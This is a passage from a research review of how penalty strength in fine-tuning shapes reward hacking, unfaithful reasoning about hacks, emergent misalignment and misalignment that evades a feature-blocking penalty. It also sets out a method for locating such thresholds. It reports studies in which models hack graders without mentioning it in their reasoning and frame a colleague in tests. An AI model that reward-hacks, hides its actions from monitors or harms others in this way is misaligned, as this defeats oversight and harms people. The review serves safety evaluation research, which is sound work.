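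Golechha and colleagues trained models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They called this reasoning unfaithful if a model hacked without mentioning it, or mentioned hacking and then did not hack. For both Olmo models, unfaithful reasoning was more common at β = 0.02 than at β = 0. The two 7-billion-parameter runs had similar hacking rates, so more hacking alone does not explain the difference. Often the model tried to solve the problem in its reasoning and then submitted a hack, even though the system prompt told it to keep its reasoning faithful.

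One sentence in their appendix calls the more strongly penalized run "better", but the figure caption and the summary both report more unfaithful reasoning in that run. The researchers caution that they have only these two comparisons and have not repeated them with more random seeds.

Golechha and colleagues suggest that a hack the model does not mention may reflect memorization, which could explain why they saw less misalignment with a stronger penalty. The ideal path provides another possible explanation for the unfaithful reasoning. A successful hack gets the same reward whether or not the reasoning mentions it, so a KL penalty should keep the ratio of mentioned to unmentioned hacks close to that of the reference policy, while an unpenalized run can drift away from it. If most of the reference policy's rare hacks follow reasoning that doesn't mention them, a stronger penalty would preserve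 that pattern. Researchers could check this by sampling the reference policy until it produced enough hacks to compare.

### Misalignment after learning to hack

Golechha and colleagues then gave the hacking models six tests of misalignment and averaged the results. Two of their most misaligned runs used Olmo 7B, which scored 4.0% at β = 0 and 4.3% at β = 0.02. In both runs, most of the score came from a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which it did 18% of the time. The highest score in this part of the study was 6.4%, for Olmo 32B at β = 0. The two Olmo 7B runs do not show the somewhat higher misalignment that the researchers expected without a penalty.

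A difference of 0.3 percentage points is much smaller than the variation between random seeds in a related experiment, where the models were taught about the loopholes through synthetic documents instead of the system prompt. Two Olmo 7B runs at β = 0 that differed only in their seed scored 12.8% and 10.0%, and framed a colleague 65% and 39% of the time.

The design also complicates comparisons across β. The researchers picked a checkpoint by hand for each run, just after hacking had peaked, so models with different penalties may have trained for different numbers of steps. They trained the comparison models, which had no opportunity to hack, only at β = 0.02, so a difference between one of these and a hacking model at β = 0 could come from the hacking, the lack of a penalty, or both.

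### Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

The most detailed sweep of emergent misalignment, in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026), uses supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The paper considers companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an online service and want to prevent broad misalignment without stopping customers from teaching the model unusual tasks.

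The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice. They added a KL penalty to the usual imitation loss and tested five penalty weights. They used a language model to judge answers to general questions, which measure broad misalignment, and to new questions from the training domain, which measure the narrow behavior. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, with broad misalignment first and the narrow behavior second.

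| KL weight | Insecure code | Legal advice | Medical advice | Security advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.1 / 3.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 1.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 / 5.7 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 / 7.5 | 0.0 / 0.6 | 0.0 / 6.6 | 0.1 / 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 3.0 / 9.2 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 / 50.2 | 18.4 / 19.6 | 10.3 / 52.5 | 13.8 / 15.1 |
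| 0.01 | 1.1 / 52.5 | 23.5 / 22.1 | 15.4 / 53.4 | 19.6 / 16.7 |
| 0 | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 |

Broad misalignment rose steadily on every dataset as the penalty weakened, apart from dips of 0.2 points or less. At the 5% level, the entry point was between 0.1 and 0.03 for all three kinds of advice, while insecure code never reached 5%. At the 1% level, the entry point was between 0.3 and 0.1 for advice and between 0.03 and 0.01 for code. No dataset had an exit point at either level.

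At the 5% level, the model gave bad answers within the domain under stronger penalties than it gave them elsewhere, on every dataset. The entry point for this narrow behavior is above 1.0 for code, between 1.0 and 0.3 for medical advice, and between 0.3 and 0.1 for legal and security advice. The order is less clear if the level is half of each behavior's rate without a penalty. The narrow behavior still appears first for code and medical advice, but for legal and security advice both entry points fall between 0.1 and 0.03.

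The gap between the two entry points determines whether a useful setting exists. For insecure code, a weight of 0.03 removed 87% of the broad misalignment and left the narrow behavior almost unchanged. The legal data had no such setting, since 0.03 still left 18.4% broad misalignment and 0.1 cut the narrow behavior by more than half.

Each figure comes from a single run, but one setting is reported twice, which gives a rough idea of the noise. In their main comparison, Kaczér and colleagues report that a weight of 0.1 reduced broad misalignment on the legal data from 25.3% to 2.2%, and the narrow behavior from 22.7% to 8.7%. Their sweep gives 3.0% and 9.2% for the same setting. The differences are small compared with the overall fall. In the larger Qwen2.5-32B, this weight also reduced broad misalignment on the legal data, from 40.8% to 5.8%, and the narrow behavior, from 31.3% to 7.7%.

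The path equations could not have predicted these entry points for broad misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues measured KL only on the training data, and neither part of their objective covers unrelated questions. A policy free to take any distribution could learn every harmful answer in the dataset without changing its other answers. Broad misalignment appears because the network uses the same weights for all prompts, so only experiments can show how a penalty on one set of prompts affects behavior on another.

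### What else the penalty prevents

The KL penalty restrains useful changes as well as harmful ones. To test this, Kaczér and colleagues created arithmetic problems in which the operators have new meanings, for example with plus and times exchanged. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B solved 30% to 38% of the problems, depending on how the operators had changed. With a KL weight of 0.1, it solved at most 1%. On problems with the usual meanings, the model scored 48% with the penalty and 37% without it.

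A simplified calculation shows why unfamiliar answers are harder to learn. Suppose the training data always have the same next token, to which the reference policy gives probability q. If the KL penalty puts the trained model first, as the paper's notation suggests, the best probability p for that token satisfies

$$p\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right] = \frac{1}{\beta},$$

where β is now the weight of KL relative to the imitation loss, so its values are not comparable with those in reinforcement learning.

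| Reference probability q | p at β = 0.1 | p at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 78% |
| 0.001 | 97% | 18% |
| 0.000001 | 68% | 9% |

An answer is correct only if every token is correct, so a five-token answer whose tokens each have a 68% chance of being correct would be right about 15% of the time. The trained models did worse than that, perhaps because one pass through the data was too short to reach the optimum, or because the reference policy gave the new answers even lower probabilities.

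But unfamiliar material is not always a problem. Before fine-tuning, the model answered none of a set of Faroese reading questions correctly. Fine-tuning raised its score to 41.6% without the penalty and 44.6% with it. These scores come from single runs, but they suggest that the altered arithmetic was an extreme case, because it required the model to replace a firmly established answer.

In a small reinforcement learning experiment, accuracy after training fell as the penalty strength β increased. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on grade-school math problems, with three seeds at each strength. Accuracy was 66% before training and, after it, 91% at β = 0, 88% at 0.1, 78% at 0.3 and 61% at 1.0. The strongest penalty therefore prevented any improvement on a task where the developer would want the model to change.

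### Penalizing internal features

Instead of penalizing every change in a model's outputs, a developer can penalize changes in the internal features that seem to cause misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents another model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Their method has three steps:

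1. Fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on bad financial advice and find the features whose activity changes most.
2. Strengthen or weaken each of these features directly, and keep the 20 that most reliably cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, with a penalty whenever one of the 20 features moves in the harmful direction.

Varying the weight of this penalty, the *blocking strength*, also produces a family of models, but a different one from the KL penalty's. Averaged over three seeds and two judge models, 40% of answers to a separate set of general questions were misaligned with no penalty, 21% at a blocking strength of 1,000, and 2.8% at 100,000. Refusals stayed rare throughout, so they don't explain the drop. But at the highest strength, 12% of answers were incoherent, off-topic or absurd. Under the KL penalty in the study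 by Kaczér and colleagues, incoherence instead fell as the weight grew, from 23% to below 1% on the legal data.

Blocking the same 20 features also reduced misalignment from six other kinds of harmful training data. At a blocking strength of 13,000, average misalignment across these domains fell by 93%, while performance on the narrow task fell by only 4%. Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran a KL sweep with nine weights from 0 to 1 on the same domains. For a similar reduction in misalignment, the KL penalty usually interfered more with the narrow task. This supports the trade-off that Kaczér and colleagues found with a different model and different data.

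The main results come from one pass through the training data. When training continued, misalignment gradually returned, even at high blocking strengths. A model trained for two passes at a blocking strength of 3,000 gave misaligned answers to about 32% of the general questions. The penalty stayed close to zero throughout, so the 20 features had not become active again.

Misalignment had apparently returned in a way that the penalty did not block. Ustaomeroglu and Qu first froze all the layers after the penalized one, but misalignment still returned. They then replaced the activity at the penalized layer with the original model's activity while the model generated its answers, and misalignment disappeared. The harmful signal was therefore already present at that layer, but in features that the penalty did not cover. When they extended the penalty to newly identified features, for a total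 of 100, misalignment was consistently lower but still depended on the length of training.

The blocking strength at which misalignment appears therefore changes as training continues. A model that looks safe after one pass may be misaligned after two, at the same strength and with almost no change in the penalty. A KL penalty covers all of a model's outputs on the training prompts, so the model cannot avoid it by using different features to produce the same outputs. But it does not directly limit outputs on other prompts. Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence that a short period of training without the KL penalty is enough for narrow misalignment to become broad.

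### Misalignment and training loss

A penalty could reduce misalignment simply by making the model learn less from the harmful data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models without a penalty and found that, for most combinations of model and dataset, those with a lower training loss on the narrow data were more misaligned on general questions.

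They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some falling smoothly and others rising and falling repeatedly. They wanted a schedule that taught the narrow task equally well but caused less broad misalignment. They looked for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower loss also had the better alignment score, and recorded the largest such advantage.

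With 24 questions, the largest advantage was 16 or 17 points out of 100, depending on the scoring method. This was probably noise, although it looks like a promising alternative solution. On a set of 320 questions about harmful behavior, the largest advantage was only about 2 points, compared with 14 to 16 points on a subset of 24. The correlation between training loss and alignment score was 0.84 on one scale and 0.75 on another for the full set, and about 0.5 on both scales for 200 general questions.

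The schedules therefore seem to have affected misalignment mainly by changing how well the model learned the harmful data. But runs with repeated rises and falls in the learning rate had almost the same loss curves when they shared a base learning rate, so there may be fewer independent comparisons than runs.

However, training loss cannot replace penalty strength as a guide to misalignment. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments, a blocking strength of 1,000 halved misalignment, while training loss rose only modestly and the model still gave bad financial advice about as often. Models trained with different penalties can have similar losses and very different rates of misalignment, though loss may be a good guide among models trained with the same objective.

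### A strong penalty before a second stage of training

Many developers train a model in several stages, and a strong penalty in one stage could affect behavior in the next. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that models trained with a larger β in DPO were more prone to reward hacking in later reinforcement learning. If this result holds, it would contradict the common advice to start from a cautious model.

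Qwen3-14B was trained with DPO on general preference data at β = 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. Each resulting model was then trained on math problems against a proxy reward, the average score of three smaller reward models. Hacking was measured by dividing the proxy reward and the true accuracy by their starting values, subtracting the second result from the first, and adding up the positive differences over the run. The total rose with β, from 31.1 at 0.310 to 43.0 at 1.000 and 145.8 at 2.379.

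The evidence is weak because Sahoo and colleagues report no repeated runs, and three results would fall in increasing order one time in six by chance. The order of three points therefore can't produce the p-value below 0.05 that they report.

The measure of hacking is a more serious problem. The difference was negative for most of each run, which by the paper's definition means that accuracy had risen more than the proxy reward, relative to their starting values. For the lowest β, it fell as far as −3 million. This can happen when the starting value is almost zero. For example, if the first test found no correct answers, the formula would divide later accuracies by about 0.0000001, and an accuracy of 36% would become 3 million. Because the total leaves out negative values, this would also make the lowest β look safer than it was.

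Two thresholds also affect the conclusions. Sahoo and colleagues date the start of hacking to the first time the difference exceeds the 75th percentile of all positive differences in the same data. A threshold chosen this way will always classify some differences as hacking, even if no model is hacking. They also recommend keeping β below 1.08, the point where a fitted curve reaches 1.5 times its minimum. The curve has three adjustable parameters and passes exactly through the three data points. A cutoff of twice the minimum would have raised the recommended limit to about 1.4.

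The second stage also differed between the models because its KL penalty grew with the β from the first stage, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of DPO. The proposed mechanism, that a large β makes the model's responses less varied, also has little support. The three DPO models had nearly identical entropy (a measure of this variety), at 0.81 to 0.82, and the proof in the paper's appendix concludes that entropy rises with β, the opposite of the claim.

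Still, the basic result is possible on the ideal path, for a simpler reason. If the two stages have different rewards, r₁ and r₂, and inverse strengths t₁ and t₂, the final policy is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{t_1 r_1(x,y) + t_2 r_2(x,y)} .$$

Suppose the first reward scores an exploit 1 point lower than an ordinary answer, while the second mistakenly rewards it. A large β in the first stage makes t₁ small, so the model learns less aversion to the exploit. Changing the first β from 0.310 to 2.379 reduces t₁ from 3.2 to 0.4, which makes the odds of the exploit more than 16 times as high at the start of the second stage. If the first reward also scored the exploit higher than an ordinary answer, a large β would lower those odds instead. A useful experiment would therefore measure how the first reward scores the exploits that appear later, and keep the second stage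 the same for all models.

### Comparing the results

The table brings together the main trends and the number of runs behind each one.

| Behavior | Penalty | Change as the penalty grew | Runs at each strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking in coding tasks | KL, β from 0 to 0.1 | Began later, but occurred at most strengths | Apparently one per model |
| Unfaithful reasoning about hacks | KL, β = 0 and 0.02 | More common | One for each of two models |
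| Misalignment after hacking, Olmo 7B | KL, β = 0 and 0.02 | 4.0% to 4.3% | One |
| Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning | KL, weights from 0 to 1 | Fell on all four datasets | One per dataset |
| Narrow harmful behavior | KL, weights from 0 to 1 | Little change at first, then fell | One per dataset |
| Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning | Internal features | Fell from 40% to 2.8% | Three |
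| Incoherent answers | Internal features | Rose to 12% at the highest strength | Three |
| Hacking in a second stage | DPO, β from 0.31 to 2.38 | Rose on the paper's measure | Apparently one |

The fall in broad misalignment is the best-supported trend. Two groups found it with different models and data, and with penalties on both outputs and internal features. Kaczér and colleagues' single KL runs are more convincing because all four datasets follow the same pattern. The exact entry points are less certain because neighboring weights differ by a factor of about three.

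There is less evidence that a stronger penalty can make a behavior more common. Unfaithful reasoning is the most important case, because people who monitor a model may rely on its reasoning to detect hacking. In Li and colleagues' earlier multiplication task, a stronger penalty also raised the share of hacks in one condition, but the network was tiny.

Unfaithful reasoning may also be the closest example here of a behavior that is common only at intermediate strengths. The Olmo models presumably hacked rarely before reinforcement learning, so hacks that their reasoning did not mention would have been rare too. These hacks were common at β = 0.02 and less common at β = 0. Their rate would therefore have risen and then fallen as the penalty weakened, with an entry point followed by an exit point. Testing more seeds and several strengths on either side of 0.02 would show whether this pattern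 is real.

These studies give less direct attention to refusals and answer length. Refusals stayed rare at every blocking strength in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments. The earlier fake-credit-card example, in which the model began to refuse as the effective penalty weakened, covered only one prompt. The closest evidence on answer length is the earlier DPO sweep on summaries, which measured length indirectly.

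## Locating entry and exit points and what it costs

Most of the sweeps described so far used two to nine penalty strengths, usually with one run at each, which is too few to locate entry points precisely. To do better, an evaluator has to decide how many models to train, how many responses to sample from each, and how far to trust the judge that labels the responses.

### The procedure

1. Choose the behaviors, the prompts and the judge, and set a level for each behavior.
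2. Measure every behavior in the reference policy, which needs no training.
3. Train models at KL strengths evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with several seeds at each.
4. Sample responses from each model and judge them. Record the achieved KL, response length and coherence as well.
5. Fit a curve to each behavior's rate and find where it crosses the level.
6. Train more models near the crossings.

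The choices in step 1 should be made before any training, because a sweep offers many chances to find something by accident. Eight behaviors and eleven strengths give 80 comparisons between neighboring models, and a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about four of them even if nothing changed. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, and set the main comparisons, the predictions and the criterion for an effect before the first run. At least one prediction was wrong, which would have been easy to obscure if the criterion had been set later.

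### Choosing the strengths

Halving β ten times, from 1 to 1/1024, requires training 11 models, or 33 with three seeds for each value. If the 11 values were instead equally spaced, ten of them would be about 0.1 or higher. The right range depends on the reward scale. The strongest penalty should keep the model close to the reference policy, and the weakest should be at least as weak as any the developer might use.

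Bisection takes fewer runs if a behavior's rate can cross its level only once. The evaluator trains a model at each end of the range and one near the middle, keeps the half that contains the crossing, and repeats. For ten intervals, this takes at most 6 models, including the two at the ends, or 18 runs.

But bisection can miss a band. In the earlier example with invented sources, the rate of unsupported claims is 18% at β = 1 and almost 100% at β = 1/1024. Both rates are above the 10% level, so the evaluator would see no crossing to bisect and would never train the model at β = 0.25, where the rate is only 5%. The full grid includes that model, although it could still miss a band narrower than a factor of two in β.

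Fitting a curve helps to estimate where a behavior's rate crosses the chosen level between two grid points. Suppose the behavior occurs in 0.4% of responses at β = 0.125 and 6% at β = 0.0625, and the chosen level is 1%. If the log-odds change linearly with t = 1/β, as they do on the ideal path when there are only two groups of responses, the crossing is at β = 0.094. With 3,000 responses, 0.4% is only 12 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 0.7%. With that uncertainty alone, the crossing could be between about 0.085 and 0.107, and a different seed could move it further.

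### Checking that the models moved

A smaller β does not always produce a model further from the reference policy. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at several values of β with the same learning rate, using five seeds for most values. The final KL was 0.54 nats per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at still smaller values the model stayed close to the reference policy.

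The explanation is that β multiplies the gradient of the DPO loss. If Δ is the bracket in that loss, the size of the gradient with respect to Δ is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta),$$

which equals β/2 at the start of training. Suppose updates stop having a noticeable effect once this gradient falls below some tolerance τ. A run with β below 2τ then never gets going, and the model moves furthest at a β of about 4.6τ. Kruzhilov estimated τ at about 0.0006, so in that setup the model at β = 1/1024 would hardly train at all. A behavior that was common at 0.002 would seem to have an exit point just below it, when in fact training had failed.

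These runs used plain gradient descent. The AdamW optimizer, which adapts its step sizes to the gradient, hides much of the effect, but Kruzhilov found the same problem under AdamW at very small β. An evaluator cannot detect the problem from the training loss, because runs with almost identical loss curves can differ several-fold in KL. Kruzhilov proposes a rescaled loss with the same optimum and a gradient that does not shrink with β. With the standard loss, an evaluator should measure KL at every grid point and treat any exit point that coincides with a fall in KL as suspect.

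The raw KL measurements are worth keeping. Raychev and colleagues kept smoothed values from their online DPO sweep, and some of these are negative, although a true KL divergence is never negative.

### How many responses to sample

If a behavior's true rate is p, the chance that n independent responses contain no instance of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%.

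| Rate to rule out | Clean responses needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of responses needed is about 3 divided by the rate if none of them contains an instance. For a rate of 0.1%, that is about 3,000 responses, and a single instance raises the number to about 4,700.

The 95% confidence level applies to each model separately. If all 11 models had a rate of exactly 0.1%, the chance that at least one would produce 3,000 clean responses would be 43%. Ruling out that rate for all 11 models together, with 95% confidence, takes about 5,400 clean responses from each.

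The evaluator can spread the responses over a fixed set of prompts. The guarantee for the average rate on that set still holds when the behavior occurs on only a few of them, but it does not extend to other prompts. For example, 30 responses to each of 100 prompts give little information about a behavior that one prompt in a thousand triggers.

Whether a result counts as clean also depends on the judge's accuracy. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would produce about 30 false alarms in 3,000 such responses. Someone has to read the flagged responses before the evaluator can conclude anything about a harmful-response rate of 0.1%.

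### What a sweep costs

The compute needed for one fine-tuning run varies by a factor of thousands. At the low end, the small reinforcement learning runs in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) took 15 to 40 minutes on average and used an extra GPU for the judge. At that speed, 33 runs in sequence would take 8 to 22 hours.

Token prices give another estimate. In one of Chaudhry's GRPO conditions, each run trained on 23 million tokens from 19,200 sampled responses. Thinking Machines, a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, charges $0.60 per million tokens for sampling from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B and $0.44 for training it, according to its price list, *Models & Pricing*. At those prices, a run of that size would cost about $24. Computing the reference policy's probabilities for each response, which a KL penalty requires, would add as much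 as $10.

For larger runs, the cost depends mainly on GPU time. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that completed rentals of Nvidia's H100 were priced at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, and gives a provisional median of $3.53 for advertised rates. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) estimates that one GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model takes 152 GPU-hours on the newer H200. The research institute Ai2 reports in *Olmo 3* (2025) that it extended the reinforcement learning of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model by 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours.

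| Type of run | One run | 18 runs | 33 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short GRPO run, 8B model, token prices | $34 | $610 | $1,100 |
| GRPO run, 7B model, 152 GPU-hours | $420 | $7,500 | $13,700 |
| Extended run, 32B model, 113,000 GPU-hours | $309,000 | $5.6 million | $10.2 million |

The last two rows are rough estimates because they use the H100 transaction price for all GPUs. They suggest that an academic group could afford a full sweep of a small model, while a sweep at the scale of the Olmo run would be a major expense even for a company.

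Evaluation is cheap by comparison. Sampling 3,000 responses for each of eight behaviors from all 33 models gives 792,000 responses. At 300 tokens each, generating them with Qwen3-8B costs about $140. A judge that reads 700 tokens per response, including the rubric and the prompt, would cost about $180 at Thinking Machines' input price for GPT-OSS-120B. Human review of the flagged responses could easily cost more than both.

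### Approximating first and retraining selectively

An evaluator can save training runs by using decoding-time realignment (DeRa) to decide where they are needed. For the 11-point grid, one possible plan is:

1. Train one model at each of four strengths: 1, 1/8, 1/64 and 1/1024.
2. Approximate the other seven strengths by mixing, each time starting from the nearest trained model with a weaker penalty. The mixing weight is then below 1, where mixing has been more reliable.
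3. For each crossing that the approximate curves show, train three seeds at the grid points on either side.
4. Train one model at each of two randomly chosen strengths where the approximation predicts no change.

With two crossings, this takes at most 4 + 12 + 2 = 18 runs, the same as bisection with three seeds, but it gives the evaluator at least an approximate rate at all 11 strengths. For the 7-billion-parameter GRPO runs, it saves about $6,200 compared with the full grid.

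The two random checks can catch behaviors that none of the four trained models has learned, which mixing would miss. If either check disagrees with the approximation, the evaluator should use the full grid instead.

### Reweighting responses between grid points

Existing responses can also yield estimates at strengths where no model exists. On the ideal path, moving from inverse strength t to t′ multiplies each response's probability by e^((t′−t)r) and rescales. An evaluator who has sampled responses to a prompt at t can therefore estimate the behavior rate at t′ as

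$$\hat p_B(t') = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,B_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{(t'-t)\,r_i},$$

where B_i is 1 if response i shows the behavior and 0 otherwise. The estimate for a set of prompts is the average over prompts. Because the weights apply to whole responses, this method avoids the token-by-token error of mixing.

In the earlier three-answer example, 6.0% of answers at β = 0.5 are exploits. To estimate the exploit rate at β = 0.33, we give ordinary, helpful and exploiting answers relative weights of 1, 7.4 and 20.1. The estimate is 16.6%, which is correct.

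The method breaks down when a few responses carry most of the weight. The usual warning sign is a low *effective sample size*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the effective sample size is about n·e^(−s²(t′−t)²). For 3,000 responses to one prompt and s = 1, it shrinks quickly:

| Change in t | Effective sample size |
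|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,336 |
| 1 | 1,104 |
| 2 | 55 |
| 3 | Less than 1 |

Reweighting therefore works over a change in t of roughly 1/s. Under a strong penalty, this covers a whole grid step, since going from β = 1 to 0.5 changes t by 1. Going from β = 1/16 to 1/32 changes t by 16, so reweighting would be useless there unless the model's responses had nearly equal rewards.

A large effective sample size does not guarantee an accurate estimate, however. Suppose the evaluator samples 3,000 answers from the reference policy in the three-answer example and reweights them to β = 0.22, where half of all answers are exploits. The sample should contain about three exploits, which gives an effective sample size of about 12. But there is a 5% chance that it contains none, in which case the estimated exploit rate is zero and the effective sample size rises to about 300. The effective sample size rises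 even though the estimate is wrong because it is calculated only from the sampled answers and cannot reflect the missing exploits.

Reweighting responses from two neighboring grid points to a strength between them gives two estimates that should agree. If they differ by more than sampling error, either the weights are unreliable or the trained models are not on the same ideal path. A more direct test is to reweight one model's responses to the neighboring grid point and compare the result with the model trained there.

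### Detecting changes without choosing a behavior first

The procedure described so far finds only behaviors the evaluator thought to measure. Physicists have a similar problem when they look for phase transitions in complicated systems. They try to find an *order parameter*, a simple quantity that captures the difference between two phases, as density does for liquid water and steam. Finding a good one takes insight into the system.

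Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, detect changes in a model's output by varying a single setting over an evenly spaced grid and comparing the text the model produces on either side of each point. For each sampled text, they use how likely each side was to produce it to compute the probability that it came from the side it was sampled from. They average these probabilities, double the result and subtract 1. The score is 0 if the two sides are indistinguishable and 1 if they are perfectly distinguishable, and its peaks mark where the output changes rapidly.

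In one test, the researchers asked Mistral-7B-Instruct whether a number was larger than 42 and varied the number. The score peaked at 42, as it should. When the prompt was only a number, the score for the Pythia models peaked between 2020 and 2021, where their output changed sharply. This is probably because their vocabulary has a single token for numbers just below 2021 but needs two from 2021 on. The method therefore cannot identify harmful changes by itself.

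The method also produced misleading peaks near 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 on the training scale when the researchers compared Pythia checkpoints one at a time. At each peak, a single checkpoint behaved differently and the next one returned almost to the earlier behavior. Comparing averages over several checkpoints on each side makes such outliers less prominent.

Nothing in the method is specific to training time, so the setting could be β. On the ideal path, the result would have a simple meaning. For a small step δt between neighboring strengths, the score is approximately

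$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\mathrm{Var}_t(r)\,(\delta t)^2 ,$$

so it mainly measures how much the proxy reward varies between responses. The spacing of the grid then affects which change stands out. With equal steps in t, the largest peak in the three-answer example comes where helpful answers replace ordinary ones. If β halves at each step, δt grows in proportion to t, and the largest peak comes where exploits replace helpful answers.

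Applying the method to a trained sweep would require several changes to the procedure:

- *More strengths.* With three models on each side of a point, an 11-point grid leaves only six points to test. Mixing could supply a denser grid.
- *Cross-scoring.* Every model in a comparison has to assign probabilities to the other models' responses, so the evaluator needs access to token probabilities.
- *Short outputs.* Arnold and colleagues generated only 10 tokens at a time. Over hundreds of tokens, small differences add up until almost any two models are perfectly distinguishable and the score stays near 1 everywhere.
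- *A baseline for seeds.* Separate training runs differ for reasons unrelated to β. The score between two seeds at the same β shows how large a difference is normal.

To find out what changed at a peak, an evaluator can use plain-English questions as order parameters, such as "Does the response exploit the grader?" A judge answers each question for samples from both sides of the peak, and the evaluator computes the same score from the answers alone. This score cannot exceed the score for the full text, so their ratio is the share of the change that the question captures. Between β = 0.33 and 0.22 in the three-answer example, asking whether an answer is an exploit captures 97% of the change, while asking whether it is an ordinary answer captures only 6%.

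Separate questions are useful because different behaviors can appear at different points. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, tested Qwen2.5-7B every two training steps during fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Fabricated claims increased from step 2, while malicious answers began at steps 14 to 16. Fabrication also rose in training on incorrect math, but malicious answers stayed close to zero. These results are for training steps, and the order along β could differ.

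### Errors in judging

Changing the judge can move an entry point even when the model stays the same. In *Position*, a paper that calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same responses with different judges and threshold rules. The share classified as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending partly on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted as misaligned.

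If a stricter judge produced rates 3.5 times as high throughout the sweep by Kaczér and colleagues, the 5% entry point for legal advice would move from the interval between 0.1 and 0.03 to the one between 0.3 and 0.1. An evaluator should therefore use the same judge and rule for the whole sweep, and report how far each entry point moves under a different judge or rule.

Fine-tuning on harmless but unusual data can also produce a measurable rate of misaligned responses. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences and found that 5.9% of its coherent responses counted as misaligned. If the level were set at 5%, this model would already be past an entry point. A sweep on matched harmless data would show how much of the curve comes from fine-tuning in general.

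A judge may also count incoherent text as misaligned. The common solution is to have the judge rate coherence separately and exclude responses that score 50 or less out of 100, but this changes the denominator of the misalignment rate. If 300 of 1,000 responses are incoherent and 35 of the rest are misaligned, the rate is 5% of coherent responses but 3.5% of all responses. An evaluator should report both rates where coherence falls along the path.

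Even an accurate overall rate can hide which behaviors changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduced EMERGE, a benchmark that scores eight behaviors separately, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous content. It has 3,202 test items and also measures coherence, refusals and general ability. For each behavior, it expresses the change from rate p₀ before fine-tuning to p₁ afterwards as a share of the largest possible increase:

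$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}.$$

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each and compared the results with the usual single rate, which comes from eight general questions. The single rate tracked the average change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But among the 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical single rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior, most often deception. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a single rate of zero but raised the discrimination score by 0.18.

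EMERGE could show, with some limits, which behaviors differ between two models in a sweep. The models already had deception rates of 46% to 70% before fine-tuning, so a fixed level of 1% is meaningless for that behavior, and a level relative to the reference policy works better. The study also used only one seed for each combination of model and dataset, so its narrow confidence intervals leave out variation between training runs.

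Response length can also create or hide an apparent change. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and then to resist becoming misaligned a second time. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths of the answers, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again.

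The apparent hysteresis in the first result was an illusion, and a sweep that lowers and then raises β could produce the same illusion if the training data associate safety with length. Evaluators should match lengths in the training data where they can and compare behavior rates among responses of similar length.

A limit on response length causes a related error. Chaudhry counted any response that reached 4,352 tokens as wrong. On the hardest problems, the limit cut off 20% to 55% of the GRPO models' responses, so Chaudhry drew no conclusions from the differences between methods on those problems. On the ordinary test problems, GRPO kept its advantage even when every truncated response from the other method counted as correct. An evaluator can run a similar check on a behavior rate by counting all truncated responses as showing the behavior, then counting none. If the crossing is nearly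 the same under both counts, truncation has little effect on it.

### Jumps, steep curves and seed noise

Suppose a behavior occurs in 2% of responses at β = 0.125 and 60% at β = 0.0625. With one run at each strength, the difference could be a jump, a steep but smooth rise, or a chance event in one run.

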